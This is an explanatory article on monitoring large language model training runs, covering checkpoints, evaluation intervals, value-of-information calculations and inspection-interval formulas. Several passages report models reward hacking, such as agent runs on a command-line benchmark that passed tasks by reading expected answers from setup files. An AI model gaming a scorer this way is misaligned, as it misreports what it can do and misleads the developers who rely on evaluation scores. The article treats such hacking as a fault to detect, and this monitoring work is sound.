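# How much compute to spend on monitoring a training run, and on which evaluations

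## Training runs, checkpoints and what monitoring can change

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set these by training the model. Thousands of specialised processors (GPUs) work through text and practice tasks for weeks or months, adjusting the parameters slightly at every step. A large run can cost tens of millions of dollars and can go wrong without crashing, so developers monitor it to learn whether it is working properly, whether it is worth finishing, and whether the model has become dangerous. They watch the measurements that the training software records during the run, and at intervals they run evaluations, which are tests of the unfinished model's abilities or behaviour.

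Evaluations use compute that could have gone into training, and their results are noisy and arrive after the run has moved on. How much to test is therefore a design decision, and much of it can be calculated once it is clear what a run consists of and what a developer can still change after it starts.

### From raw text to a finished model

Pre-training comes first and takes most of the compute. The model reads text broken into tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. In the notation of *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), training looks for the parameters θ that maximise

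Σₜ log P_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token at position t. Developers usually track the same quantity averaged per token and with its sign reversed, and call it the loss. A loss of 0.9 means that the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 0.41 (e^−0.9), taking the geometric mean over tokens.

The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence published an unusually full account of its runs in *K2-Horizon* (2026). It pre-trained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens in 450,000 steps, or about 34 million tokens per step. It then trained the model on 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data, with much longer documents, in a shorter stage now commonly called mid-training.

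Post-training then turns a text predictor into a model people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, the model still learns to predict tokens, but from demonstrations of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores each attempt, and the update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Fine-tuning usually comes first. The pipeline in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), for example, consists of pre-training, mid-training, training on long documents, fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, in that order. The K2 Team reversed the usual order for its largest model. It trained five copies with reinforcement learning in different domains, merged them, and then fine-tuned the merged model.

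A warning sign in one stage of training may mean little in another. Pre-training loss measures fairly directly what pre-training aims to improve, but in reinforcement learning a rising reward can also come from reward hacking, where the model exploits flaws in the scoring instead of doing the intended task. Even in pre-training, the loss can rise when nothing is wrong. For example, when the K2 Team changed its data mixture partway through, the average loss went from 0.88 over the last 2,000 steps of the old phase to 1.10 over the first 100 steps of the new one. The two phases used different text, so their losses are not comparable.

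### Saving a checkpoint and testing one

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's parameters at one point in training. Developers can test it later using only the parameters, but they need more to resume training from it. Prime Intellect, whose software trains models with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, also saves the state of the optimizer (the update rule, which keeps its own running statistics), the state of the learning-rate schedule, and counts of the steps and tokens used so far.

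Teams save checkpoints often mainly so they can recover from crashes. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), Hugging Face's account of training its 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3, lists recovery from failures as the first purpose of checkpoints and evaluation as the second. Hugging Face saved every two hours, so if a machine failed, the run would lose at most two hours of training.

Saving a checkpoint and evaluating it are separate decisions, and projects handle them differently. For SmolLM3, every save automatically launched an evaluation job. The K2 Team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps but kept only a subset for evaluation, usually one per 5,000 steps. Over 450,000 steps, that is about 1,800 saves and 90 checkpoints kept for evaluation. The evaluation interval, h, is the training time between successive evaluations of the same kind. It cannot be shorter than the interval between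 saves, but it can be many times longer.

If a checkpoint scores badly, a developer can test the unevaluated checkpoints saved since the last evaluation to find out when the problem began, provided they still exist. Often they don't. The K2 Team deleted older checkpoints to save storage, and the final weights of its largest model alone take up 758 gigabytes.

In its guide to training deep-learning models, Google recommends spacing evaluations by training steps rather than by time, because interruptions would otherwise distort the curves. The two are equivalent when a run proceeds at a steady pace, and h is measured in days in later calculations.

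### Pausing the run or testing alongside it

The simplest arrangement, according to Google, is synchronous: training stops, the same machines run the evaluation, and training resumes. Google notes that evaluation needs less memory per example than training, so it can use larger batches, which partly offsets the delay. Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library has evaluation built into its training loop and can also run one full evaluation before training begins. Because this initial evaluation adds time, the *Transformers documentation* recommends it mainly for first runs or after a change to the scoring code.

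In the parallel arrangement, other machines evaluate the checkpoint while training continues. In the setup described in LMMs Engine's *Asynchronous Checkpoint Evaluation During Training*, the training program saves a checkpoint and submits a job to an evaluation server. A background process checks every few seconds whether the job has finished. The program logs the score against the training step that produced the checkpoint, although the run has moved past that step by the time the score arrives.

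Whether pausing training for an evaluation costs more than running it in parallel on separate machines depends on how well the evaluation spreads over many GPUs. Suppose an evaluation needs 2,000 GPU-hours and the training cluster has 10,000 GPUs, each costing 2 dollars an hour. If the work divides perfectly, pausing the whole cluster takes 12 minutes and costs 4,000 dollars, the same as renting separate machines. If the evaluation can use only 500 GPUs, it takes four hours. It still costs 4,000 dollars on separate machines, but pausing the cluster costs 80,000 dollars every time. Running the evaluation in parallel can also waste four hours of training, worth the same 80,000 dollars, but only when something is wrong with the run.

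Evaluations often leave GPUs idle. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter*, a 2024 study of one computing cluster, found that most jobs on the cluster were evaluations. In a test on HumanEval, a set of small programming problems, loading the model and preparing the data took 29.5 per cent of the time, and the GPUs sat idle for another 19 per cent while ordinary processors checked the answers, so the GPUs did no computation for about half of the time. Putting several tests into one job spreads the loading time across them. Hugging Face also made use of idle hardware by running evaluations on a spare machine that it kept ready in case another failed.

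### What there is to measure

The signals that take the least extra compute are the numbers that training already produces. At every step the software can log the loss, the size of the gradient (the computed direction and strength of the next adjustment), and the speed of the run. Reinforcement learning adds the reward of each attempt and the probabilities the model gave to its own answers. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that these only need to be recorded. A program can therefore watch all these signals continuously. The K2 Team's monitor checked the recent losses every 30 minutes. If the loss stayed above 0.97 for ten consecutive steps and exceeded 1.2 in at least one of them, the monitor returned the run to the last checkpoint before the trouble. When only a looser test was met, it notified the engineers.

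Such a monitor detects only faults that show in the loss, and it detects them late. The K2 Team checked whether the gradient gave earlier warning of a sudden jump and found a signal only in the last ten steps, so close to the onset that it may have been part of the jump. Other faults never show in the loss. SmolLM3 trained smoothly for two days, with a falling loss and rising test scores, but at about one trillion tokens it was doing worse than its smaller predecessor had at the same point. The software had set random seeds incorrectly, which gave the same starting values to parts of the model that should have had different ones.

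A set of automated benchmarks exposed that mistake. These are fixed collections of questions, or items, that a program can pose and mark. Running them takes GPU time, and interpreting the scores requires earlier results for comparison. Without the evaluations it had kept of the earlier model's intermediate checkpoints, Hugging Face could not have seen that the scores were low. Benchmarks can also give false alarms. During mid-training of the K2 Team's 3.7-billion-parameter model, scores on a general knowledge benchmark and a school mathematics benchmark fell by about 28 and 15 percentage points, with no matching change in the loss. By the next evaluated checkpoint, both scores were higher than before the drop, so halting the run because of it would have been a mistake.

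Long agentic tests and tests run by experts take the most resources. In an agentic test, the model uses tools to carry out a task over many turns. The K2 Team ran its finished flagship on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks in which the model uses a live command line, with eight attempts at each task. At an average of about 25 turns per attempt, one score took nearly 18,000 turns. Another model then had to read the transcripts to check the score. It judged that 24 of the 500 successes came from reward hacking, such as reading the expected answer in a setup file. Counting those as failures lowered the pass rate from 70.2 to 66.9 per cent.

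Compute budgets leave out the expert time that some evaluations need. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers automated tests, human-run tests of biological and chemical risk, and assessments by outside organisations. Anthropic takes snapshots at various points in training, but most of the card's results come from the final ones. Less formal human testing can be useful earlier. Benchmark scores had not revealed that Hugging Face's data-processing code had deleted every system message (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) from the training data, but the team discovered this by talking to intermediate checkpoints.

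### What a result can lead to

After most evaluation results, training continues unchanged, as it should. The value of information from an evaluation is the expected gain from making a decision after seeing the result rather than before, so it is zero if no result could have changed a decision.

A doubtful result needs investigation. Testing the next checkpoint may be enough, as it would have been for the 3.7-billion-parameter model, but new training runs may also be needed. To find the seed bug, Hugging Face trained a smaller model twice, with and without the suspect component, and compared the results. The company estimates that the whole episode, including the restart, used 46,080 GPU-hours, a sixth of what the main run used.

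Rolling back means returning to a checkpoint from before the problem began and resuming training from there. The K2 Team did this 40 times while pre-training its flagship model, in addition to routine restarts from the latest checkpoint. Choosing how far back to go takes judgement. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from step 199,500 but kept failing at nearly the same place, and it got past that point only after engineers returned to step 196,000. SmolLM3's fault was present from the first step, so every checkpoint had it and the team restarted training from the beginning.

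Sometimes the training run is working properly but the data needs fixing. When mathematics and code scores lagged in SmolLM2, the predecessor of SmolLM3, Hugging Face built new datasets and introduced them partway through training. In reinforcement learning, the equivalent is to repair the tasks or the reward. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that the models' developers audited transcripts throughout training, closed the loopholes they found, and set the reward for confirmed hacks to zero. The share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2 per cent.

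The last option is to stop the run for good, because finishing it is not worth the remaining cost or because the model has become too dangerous to train further. Google's guide describes machinery for early stopping as usually unnecessary, and recommends fixing the length of the run in advance, keeping the best checkpoints, and choosing among them at the end. This is sensible for a small experiment with a fixed budget. It works poorly for a run that costs tens of millions, because stopping a hopeless run halfway saves half the money, and it does not address danger.

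### The choices to make, and a run to make them on

A monitoring plan has to specify the evaluation interval, the number of items in each evaluation, the metrics, and the alarm level, which is the score at which someone stops the run or investigates. Together these determine the total budget. Each choice affects the others. For example, using more items makes a score less noisy (later sections use measurements to show how much), but each evaluation then takes more compute, which is a reason to run fewer of them. A stricter alarm level catches more faults but also raises more false alarms when the run is healthy.

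All the worked numbers that follow refer to one invented example, the reference run. Its figures are illustrative and describe no actual model.

| Quantity | Value in the reference run |
|---|---|
| Length | 90 days |
| Hardware | 10,000 GPUs at 2 dollars an hour |
| Cost of training | 480,000 dollars a day, 43.2 million in all |
| Fault rate (λ) | 2/90 a day, or two silent faults expected per run |
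| One standard evaluation pass | 4,000 dollars |
| Effect of a fault | spoils all training after it until someone finds it |

A fault here is any event after which further training is wasted or harmful until someone intervenes, such as a software bug, bad data or reward hacking. A fault is "silent" if it doesn't show up in the signals that take no extra compute, which excludes the loss spikes that the K2 Team's monitor handled. The rate of two silent faults per run is an assumption. SmolLM3's month of training had one clear case, in a run that used about 1/78 as many GPU-hours as the one considered here. The assumption that a fault spoils all later training is deliberately harsh, since SmolLM3 kept improving despite its bug. But Hugging Face expected to end up with a model no better than its predecessor at almost twice the training cost, and discarded the work.

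The evaluation share is the compute spent on evaluations divided by the compute spent on training. If a standard pass runs every h days, the share is 4,000 / (480,000 × h), or 1/(120h). One pass a day costs 360,000 dollars over the run, a share of 0.83 per cent. A pass every two hours, as often as Hugging Face saved and tested checkpoints, would cost 4.32 million dollars, or 10 per cent.

This must be weighed against the cost of detection delay, the time from the start of a fault to the decision to act on it. Each hour of delay wastes 20,000 dollars, the price of five passes. If faults occur at random at a constant rate λ and nobody tests, the expected healthy training time before the first fault or the end of the run is (1 − e^(−90λ))/λ, about 39 days. The other 51 days, worth about 24.5 million dollars, are wasted.

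## What an evaluation is worth: value of information and the payoff from stopping early

A standard evaluation pass on the reference run costs $4,000, and undetected faults would waste more than half of the budget, so some testing is worthwhile. But whether a particular test is worth running at a given moment depends on how likely a fault is and what the developer would do differently after seeing the result.

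In the 1960s, decision theorists worked out how to calculate what information is worth. Raiffa and Schlaifer, in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), developed methods for applying utility and subjective probability to practical sampling problems, including how to value a sample. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) gives the example of a construction company bidding for a contract. Learning the lowest rival bid is worth the profit the company can expect if it bids with that knowledge, minus the profit it can expect without it.

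### From perfect information to a noisy test

Suppose a developer must choose an action a, and the net benefit NB(a, θ) depends on something unknown, θ. Here θ is whether the run has a fault. With no further information, the developer can only pick the action with the best average result. If someone revealed θ first, the developer could pick the best action for each case. The average gain from this is the expected value of perfect information:

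EVPI = E_θ[max_a NB(a, θ)] − max_a E_θ[NB(a, θ)].

The two terms contain the same quantities and differ only in whether the developer chooses after learning θ or before.

Real tests do not reveal θ. They produce data Z, such as a benchmark score, and the developer uses Z to revise the probabilities. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* gives the matching formula for the expected value of sample information, which in the same notation is

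EVSI = E_Z[max_a E_θ|Z[NB(a, θ)]] − max_a E_θ[NB(a, θ)].

The expected net benefit of sampling is ENBS = EVSI − C_Z, where C_Z is the cost of the test. A test is worth running when ENBS is positive.

The developer calculates all three quantities before seeing any result, by averaging over the possible results. EVSI is never negative, since the developer can always ignore a result, and it is never larger than EVPI. EVPI is also easier to calculate, which makes it a useful first check. If a test costs more than the EVPI, it is not worth running.

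### One decision at day 45

Halfway through the reference run, 21.6 million dollars of training remain. Suppose the developer puts the chance of a silent fault at 10 per cent. Continuing with a faulty run wastes all the remaining money. Pausing to investigate costs 1 million dollars, or about 50 hours of the whole cluster, and we assume it always finds any fault. The available test detects 90 per cent of faults (its power, β) and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of healthy runs (α).

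| Plan | Cost if the run is healthy (million dollars) | Cost if it has a fault | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue without testing | 0 | 21.6 | 2.16 |
| Pause without testing | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Test, and pause only after an alarm | 0.05 | 3.06 | 0.351 |
| Learn the truth, and pause only if there is a fault | 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Without the test, the developer should pause, which costs $1.0 million. With the test, the expected cost falls to $0.351 million, so the test is worth $0.649 million, or $0.645 million after paying for it. Perfect information would be worth $0.9 million. Most of the expected cost with the test, $0.216 million, comes from the one in ten faults that the test misses.

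The 10 per cent figure is realistic for this run. If two faults are expected in 90 days and the run was last known to be healthy 4.7 days ago, that is the chance that a fault has started since.

Now suppose that the developer confirmed an hour ago that the run was healthy. The chance of a fault is then about 0.1 per cent, and the expected cost of continuing is only 21,600 dollars. Out of 100,000 such runs, the test would set off an alarm in 90 of the 100 with a fault and in 4,995 of the 99,900 healthy ones, so only 1.8 per cent of alarms would indicate a real fault. Continuing after an alarm has an expected cost of about 0.38 million dollars, which is still less than the 1 million dollars a pause would cost. The developer should continue whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing and running it would waste 4,000 dollars.

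Perfect information would still be worth 20,600 dollars in this second case, but the test raises too many false alarms for an alarm to justify a pause. If it raised them on 1 per cent of healthy runs instead of 5, pausing would be justified and the test would be worth about 8,500 dollars.

### When a test is worthless

Pausing is better when the chance of a fault exceeds the cost of a pause divided by the loss it prevents, here 1/21.6, or 4.6 per cent. A test can change the decision only if an alarm leaves the probability above that threshold and a clean result leaves it below. An alarm multiplies the odds of a fault by β/α, which is 18 for this test, and a clean result multiplies them by (1 − β)/(1 − α), or about 0.105. The test therefore has value only when the prior chance of a fault is between 0.27 and 31.6 per cent. Below that range, the developer would continue even after an alarm,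 and above it, the developer should skip the test and investigate.

A test is worth most when the decision is close. Within the range, its value peaks at 0.81 million dollars when the prior chance is 4.6 per cent and the developer has no reason to prefer either action.

So for each evaluation a team keeps, someone should be able to say in advance which result would lead to which action. *From More to Better* (2026), a paper on experimentation in AI products, similarly argues that every evaluation should have a clear role in a decision, though it does not require every evaluation to be able to block a launch. A test of one debugging task can be worth running because it shows engineers what to fix.

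### Why half a test may be worth nothing

A cheaper test with less power can lose all of its value. At day 45, with a 10 per cent chance of a fault and false alarms held at 5 per cent, lowering the power from 90 to 50 per cent means that a clean result still leaves a 5.5 per cent chance of a fault. That is above the 4.6 per cent threshold for pausing, so the developer pauses whatever the result. The test is worth nothing until its power reaches about 58.5 per cent, and each additional percentage point is then worth 20,600 dollars.

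Economists have known this pattern since 1984, when Radner and Stiglitz showed that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has no marginal value. Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, restate the theorem and sketch why it holds. Let k be the amount of information and q(z | θ, k) the probability of result z when the truth is θ. At k = 0, results are unrelated to the truth, so the decision-maker takes the same action a₀ after every result. A slight increase in k changes the expected payoff at the rate

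Σ_θ p(θ) NB(a₀, θ) Σ_z ∂q(z | θ, k)/∂k.

The probabilities of all results must add up to 1, so their rates of change add up to 0, and the whole expression is zero. Adjusting the action to the result brings no first-order gain either, because a₀ was already the best choice. So if more information eventually becomes valuable, its value must rise at an increasing rate somewhere. This means nobody should buy a small amount of information. As the price falls, the best amount to buy jumps from none to a substantial quantity.

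The theorem requires result probabilities that change smoothly near zero information and a best action that does not jump. A developer who is exactly undecided between pausing and continuing violates the second condition, because even a slight hint settles the choice. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, objects more generally that the theorem's conclusion depends on how one measures the amount of information. He measures it by how far results move beliefs on average, and lets the decision-maker choose the best test for each amount. Under those assumptions, even a little information has positive marginal value, and that marginal value never rises as the amount grows.

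The earlier example of an hour-old clean result shows how this can happen. At a 0.1 per cent chance of a fault, the test with 90 per cent power and 5 per cent false alarms was worth nothing. A test that found only one fault in ten but never raised a false alarm would be worth about 2,060 dollars, because any alarm would prove there was a fault. A small testing budget is better spent on a check whose occasional positive result is conclusive, if one exists, than on a less conclusive one. Developers cannot have tests made to specification, as Whitmeyer's decision-maker can. With a given benchmark, they can mainly vary the number of items, and Chade and Schlee construct a case where the value of information grows at an increasing rate with the number of observations. The older warning is the safer guide for a developer thinking of shrinking a benchmark to save compute.

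### How health economists size clinical trials

Health economists have used these formulas far more than AI developers have. Like an evaluation, a clinical trial costs money, gives a noisy answer, and matters only through the decision that follows, usually whether a health service should adopt a treatment. To apply the formulas, economists have to measure health and money on one scale. In Britain, a treatment typically counts as cost-effective if it costs less than 20,000 to 30,000 pounds per extra year of life in full health.

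Flight, Brennan and colleagues (2025) explain how the value of information determines the size of a trial in *Value-adaptive clinical trial designs for efficient delivery of publicly funded trials*. Each additional patient makes the estimate more precise and reduces the chance of choosing the wrong treatment, but by less than the patient before. The best size is where the expected benefit of one more patient equals the cost of recruiting them. If earlier evidence already strongly favours one treatment, a trial is not worth running, just as a test is not worth repeating an hour after a clean result.

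They applied the method retrospectively to three British trials and simulated what each would have achieved at its original size, at the best fixed size, and with the option of stopping early.

| Trial | Original size (pairs of patients) | Best fixed size | Average size with early stopping | Gain in net benefit with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery or a sling for a broken upper arm | 125 | 112 | 73 | 0.27% |
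| Computer speech therapy after a stroke | 95 | 435 | 166 | 6.7% |
| Hydroxychloroquine for arthritis of the hand | 124 | 177 | 174 | 0.19% |

The speech-therapy trial was too small because it left considerable doubt about which treatment was better value. It shows that a design based on conventional statistical targets can be far from the best size without anyone noticing. In the other two trials, quite large changes in size made almost no difference to the total benefit. For the arm trial, the advantage of stopping early was mainly a lower research cost, 1.25 million pounds instead of 1.47 million. People planning evaluations with rough inputs will therefore often lose little if they miss the best size by a modest amount.

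Other health studies show the same shape of curve. *Cost-Effectiveness of Metoclopramide, Paracetamol, and Ceftriaxone for the Prevention of Infections* analysed treatments for elderly stroke patients. The value of a new study rose from 1,697 to 7,549 euros per person as its size grew, with each increase adding less, while perfect information was worth 8,959 euros. *Potential Cost-Effectiveness of Maternal Influenza Immunisation in Low-Income Countries* found that perfect information was worth most when the price put on health was around 100 to 125 dollars, where the choice between vaccinating and doing nothing was most uncertain.

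Health economists can often base their prior probabilities on earlier trials and published costs. A developer starting a new kind of training run has much less evidence to use, which limits the comparison.

### What an early halt saves

The 21.6 million dollars at stake on day 45 is the cost of the training still to come. That cost falls by 480,000 dollars a day, so a halt on day 80 can save at most 4.8 million. The value of a test changes over the run in a less obvious way. The table keeps the chance of a fault at 10 per cent throughout and counts only compute.

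| Day | Training still to come (million dollars) | Expected cost without the test | Expected cost with the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38.4 | 1.0 | 0.519 | 0.481 |
| 45 | 21.6 | 1.0 | 0.351 | 0.649 |
| 69 | 10.1 | 1.0 | 0.236 | 0.764 |
| 80 | 4.8 | 0.48 | 0.183 | 0.297 |
| 85 | 2.4 | 0.24 | 0.159 | 0.081 |
| 87 | 1.4 | 0.144 | 0.144 | 0 |

Early in the run, so much money is at stake that a 10 per cent chance of a fault justifies an investigation even without the test, and relying on a test that misses one fault in ten is risky. The test's value peaks around day 69, when pausing and continuing cost about the same. It then falls quickly, and by day 87 even an alarm does not justify spending a million dollars to save the last 1.4 million.

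Stopping early also saves calendar time. If a fault spoils a 90-day run from the start and the developer finds it only at the end, a full repeat ends on day 180. If the developer finds it on day 45, the repeat can end on day 135. But acting on an alarm takes time. *BootSeer* (2025), a study of start-up delays in industrial training, notes that engineers may restart a rolled-back run several times for debugging, and that each restart adds substantial overhead at large scale.

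Medical trials face a similar trade-off, because patients may stay on the worse treatment while the study continues. Dymock, Marsh and colleagues (2026) include this cost in *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information*. They recalculate the net benefit of continuing at every interim analysis and stop recruiting once it is no longer positive. In one simulated comparison of two ways to protect infants from a respiratory virus, collecting data was worth 121 million Australian dollars at the outset. After the first analysis, the net benefit of continuing was minus 77 million, because the results favoured the strategy that was not yet in use and further study would have delayed the switch. Similarly, a developer who already has strong evidence of a fault loses money by letting the run continue while more tests finish.

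A test late in a run can still prevent harm when there is little compute left to save, because a fault that makes the finished model dangerous can do its damage after release. Suppose an undetected fault would cause 10 million dollars of harm in addition to the wasted training, and that a pause would prevent that harm. The day-87 test, which is worth nothing if we count only compute, is then worth 0.75 million dollars. The potential harm may also grow towards the end of a run if the model becomes more capable.

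The 2019 paper *Value of Information* points out that costs and benefits must be on one scale before anyone can maximise the difference between them, but AI developers have no agreed price for harm comparable to the British threshold for a year of healthy life. Often, though, they only need to know whether the harm exceeds a break-even figure. On day 87, an alarm justifies a pause if the harm is above about 60,000 dollars. On day 45, when the probability of a fault is only 0.1 per cent, the break-even figure is about 35 million dollars. A developer who believes a fault could cause damage on that scale should test for it even when it is very unlikely.

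### Guessed probabilities, later runs and ignored alarms

All of these results depend on a prior probability of a fault, which is a guess for faults that nobody has seen before. The guess can be quite wrong without changing the decision to test. At day 45, the test is worth its 4,000-dollar cost at any prior between 0.3 and 31 per cent. One silent fault in one run, as in SmolLM3, is weak evidence, statistically compatible with anything from 0.03 to 5.6 faults per run. In the reference run, that implies a chance between 0.13 and 25 per cent that a fault has started in the past 4.7 days, and testing is worthwhile across nearly all of that range. The cost of a pause is uncertain too. If acting on an alarm cost a sixth of the run, as it did for SmolLM3, it would cost 7.2 million dollars in the reference run. The test would then be worth 0.97 million dollars, more than before, because false investigations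 would be so expensive and the developer would otherwise risk continuing.

The assumed power of the test is a more serious weakness. A benchmark may catch 90 per cent of the faults its designers foresaw and none of the others. If half of all faults are unforeseen, its real power is 45 per cent, below the 58.5 per cent required at a 10 per cent prior. A developer who trusts a clean result would do worse than one who investigates without testing.

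Measured power can be low. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether forecasting methods and language models could distinguish 100 failing training runs from 200 healthy ones before the failures happened. With one false alarm allowed per five healthy runs, the best monitor caught 41 per cent of failing runs, excluding a rule that read the same quantity used to define many of the failures. Language models that also saw each run's settings and code did no better than a simpler statistical method applied to the curves. A single test on day 45 with those error rates would have value only for priors between about 2.3 and 6.2 per cent. These monitors read training logs, and a benchmark can measure things that the logs do not contain, so its power may well be higher. But a developer should measure that power, for example by planting known faults in small runs,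 before relying on a figure like 90 per cent.

Another fair objection is that the calculation leaves out a result's value to later runs. The predecessor's scores that exposed SmolLM3's seed bug might have seemed worthless if judged only by their use in the predecessor's own run. Health economists count everyone a result could help. *Prioritisation and design of clinical trials* multiplies the value per patient by the number of those patients and compares the total with the cost of the trial. A developer can likewise add the expected gain in each later run that will use the result. The figures for day 45 leave out these gains, so they understate the value of tests whose scores will serve as a baseline. A score still has this extra value only if some later decision depends on it.

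The calculation also assumes that the developer responds correctly to each result, but people may dismiss an alarm. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes the general point that the value of information is an upper limit on what someone gains when they use a signal imperfectly. The gain can be negative. Suppose the day-45 developer continues after every clean result but overrides four alarms in ten. The expected cost is then 1.07 million dollars, slightly more than the 1.0 million for pausing without a test. The test pays off only if the developer acts on at least 64 per cent of the alarms.

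Zhang and Esposito (2026) prove in *Reliability of AI Agents* that, in the extreme case where repairs cannot depend on what an evaluation finds, the evaluation has zero gross value, however often one runs it. They studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews. Evaluation findings arrived about every fortnight for five months, but the company changed the production system only three times. The records do not show whether engineers lacked the time to respond or preferred to bundle their changes. Either way, a company in that position may gain more from faster repairs than from more frequent tests.

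One remedy is to decide on the response in advance and automate it, so that it works even at night when nobody is watching. In *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026), a separate program compares the model's loss on held-out text with a reference curve and stops the run if the loss is more than 5 per cent above the curve in three consecutive evaluations. The program also leaves a marker on disk so the software that restarts crashed runs can distinguish a deliberate stop from a crash.

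*Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* (2026) estimates that a large fraction of the compute in sweeps of many trial runs goes to runs whose failure was foreseeable, but it opposes fully automatic termination because a wrong prediction could end a good run before anyone can override it. This is a strong argument against letting a program delete a run or give its machines to another project, but a much weaker one against an automatic pause that saves a checkpoint and lets a person decide whether to resume. A false alarm then costs the reference run 20,000 dollars for each hour the cluster waits.

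## How often to evaluate

Repeating a test an hour after a clean result is usually useless, but the chance that a fault has started since then grows with time. The evaluation interval should be long enough for that chance to justify the compute another test uses, and short enough that a fault can't waste much training in the meantime. For a perfect test, which always reveals a fault and never raises a false alarm, a short calculation gives the best interval. Later sections drop this assumption.

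### The square-root rule

Let c be the cost of one evaluation, h the interval in days, λ the fault rate and L the loss for each day that a fault goes undetected. Testing costs c/h a day. A fault is about equally likely to start at any point between two evaluations, so it runs for h/2 days on average before the next one reveals it. Late detection therefore costs λLh/2 a day, and the total is

C(h) = c/h + λLh/2.

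The derivative, −c/h² + λL/2, is zero at

h = √(2c/(λL)).

In the reference run, c is 4,000 dollars, λ is 2/90 and L is 480,000 dollars, so h = √0.75 ≈ 0.87 days, or about 21 hours. The team would run 104 passes, which would cost 0.96 per cent of the training budget. At the best interval, the expected cost of late detection equals the cost of the passes, so it adds another 0.96 per cent.

| Interval | Cost of testing (dollars) | Expected loss from late detection | Total | Share of training cost |
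|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 4,320,000 | 40,000 | 4,360,000 | 10.1% |
| 12 hours | 720,000 | 240,000 | 960,000 | 2.2% |
| 0.87 days | 416,000 | 416,000 | 831,000 | 1.9% |
| 1 day | 360,000 | 480,000 | 840,000 | 1.9% |
| 2 days | 180,000 | 960,000 | 1,140,000 | 2.6% |
| 7 days | 51,000 | 3,360,000 | 3,411,000 | 7.9% |

The total changes little near the minimum. Using an interval k times the best one multiplies the minimum total by ½(k + 1/k), so testing at half or twice the best frequency adds 25 per cent. Testing once a day adds only 1 per cent, and a daily test can finish when people are at work to read the result.

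This flatness helps because nobody knows λ well. A fourfold error in λ changes h by a factor of two. SmolLM3 had one silent fault, which is consistent with a true rate of anywhere from 0.03 to 5.6 per run. If the reference run's true rate were 5.6, the best interval would be about 12 hours, and a team testing every 0.87 days would spend 14 per cent more than necessary. If it were 0.03, the best interval would be a week, and the team would overspend by about 320,000 dollars, or 0.7 per cent of the run's cost.

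### Where the rule comes from

Barlow, Hunter and Proschan studied this problem in 1963 for equipment whose failure shows only when someone inspects it, such as standby generators and stored missiles. Kaio and Osaki (1988) restate the model in *Inspection policies*. Each inspection has a fixed cost, as does each unit of time between a failure and its discovery, and the planner chooses inspection times that minimise the expected total cost.

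For a constant failure rate, the exact best interval solves

e^(λh) − (1 + λh) = λc/L,

according to *Inspection Policies*, a chapter of Nakagawa's textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*. In the reference run the exact answer is about four minutes shorter than the square-root rule's. The approximation is this good because the chance of a fault in any one interval is only about 2 per cent. The chapter also notes that the square-root rule has the same form as the classical formula for how often to reorder stock, where the fixed cost of an order takes the place of the cost of an inspection.

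In 1974, J. W. Young derived the same formula for computers that crash, and J. T. Daly refined it in 2006. Saving a checkpoint holds up the computation for a time T_s. A crash, which happens every T_f on average, destroys all work since the last save. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, give a short derivation. With a save every T_c, the time lost per crash is

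(T_f/T_c)·T_s + T_c/2 + T_r,

where T_r is the time needed to recover. The minimum is at T_c = √(2·T_f·T_s). The evaluation rule is the same formula in units of money. One pass on the reference run costs as much as 12 minutes of training and silent faults arrive every 45 days, and √(2 × 12 minutes × 45 days) is again 0.87 days.

The derivation assumes memoryless failures, meaning the chance of a failure doesn't depend on how long ago the last one happened. Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on checkpointing strategies*, note that other distributions fit real processor failures better, and that the best schedule for those distributions is unknown. They still recommend the formula because it has performed well in many settings where the assumption fails.

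### What recent runs found with the formula

Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) compares the formula with practice on a 504-GPU cluster that trained a 102-billion-parameter model. Training ended abnormally every 56.2 hours on average. The run had three phases, with text sequences of up to about 4,000, 32,000 and 100,000 tokens. The last column of the table shows the formula's results for Lablup's measurements.

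| Phase | Time per save | Actual interval | Best interval | Time spent saving | Total time lost | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 18 s | 133.5 min | 44.9 min | 0.22% | 2.20% | 1.33% |
| 32K | 31.7 s | 199 min | 59.7 min | 0.27% | 3.22% | 1.77% |
| 100K | 30 s | 81.5 min | 58.1 min | 0.61% | 1.82% | 1.72% |

In the first two phases, the team saved checkpoints about a third as often as it should have, and nearly all of the overhead came from repeating lost work. Even so, saving too rarely wasted only about 0.9 per cent of training time in the first phase and 1.5 per cent in the second. In the last phase, the interval between saves was 1.4 times the best one, and the overhead was within 0.1 percentage points of the minimum.

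Lablup also measured an average loss of 0.98 hours of training across 23 abnormal terminations, close to the 1.1 hours that the formula predicts for the first phase. The losses were less evenly distributed than the theory assumes, because operators deliberately stopped some runs just after a save.

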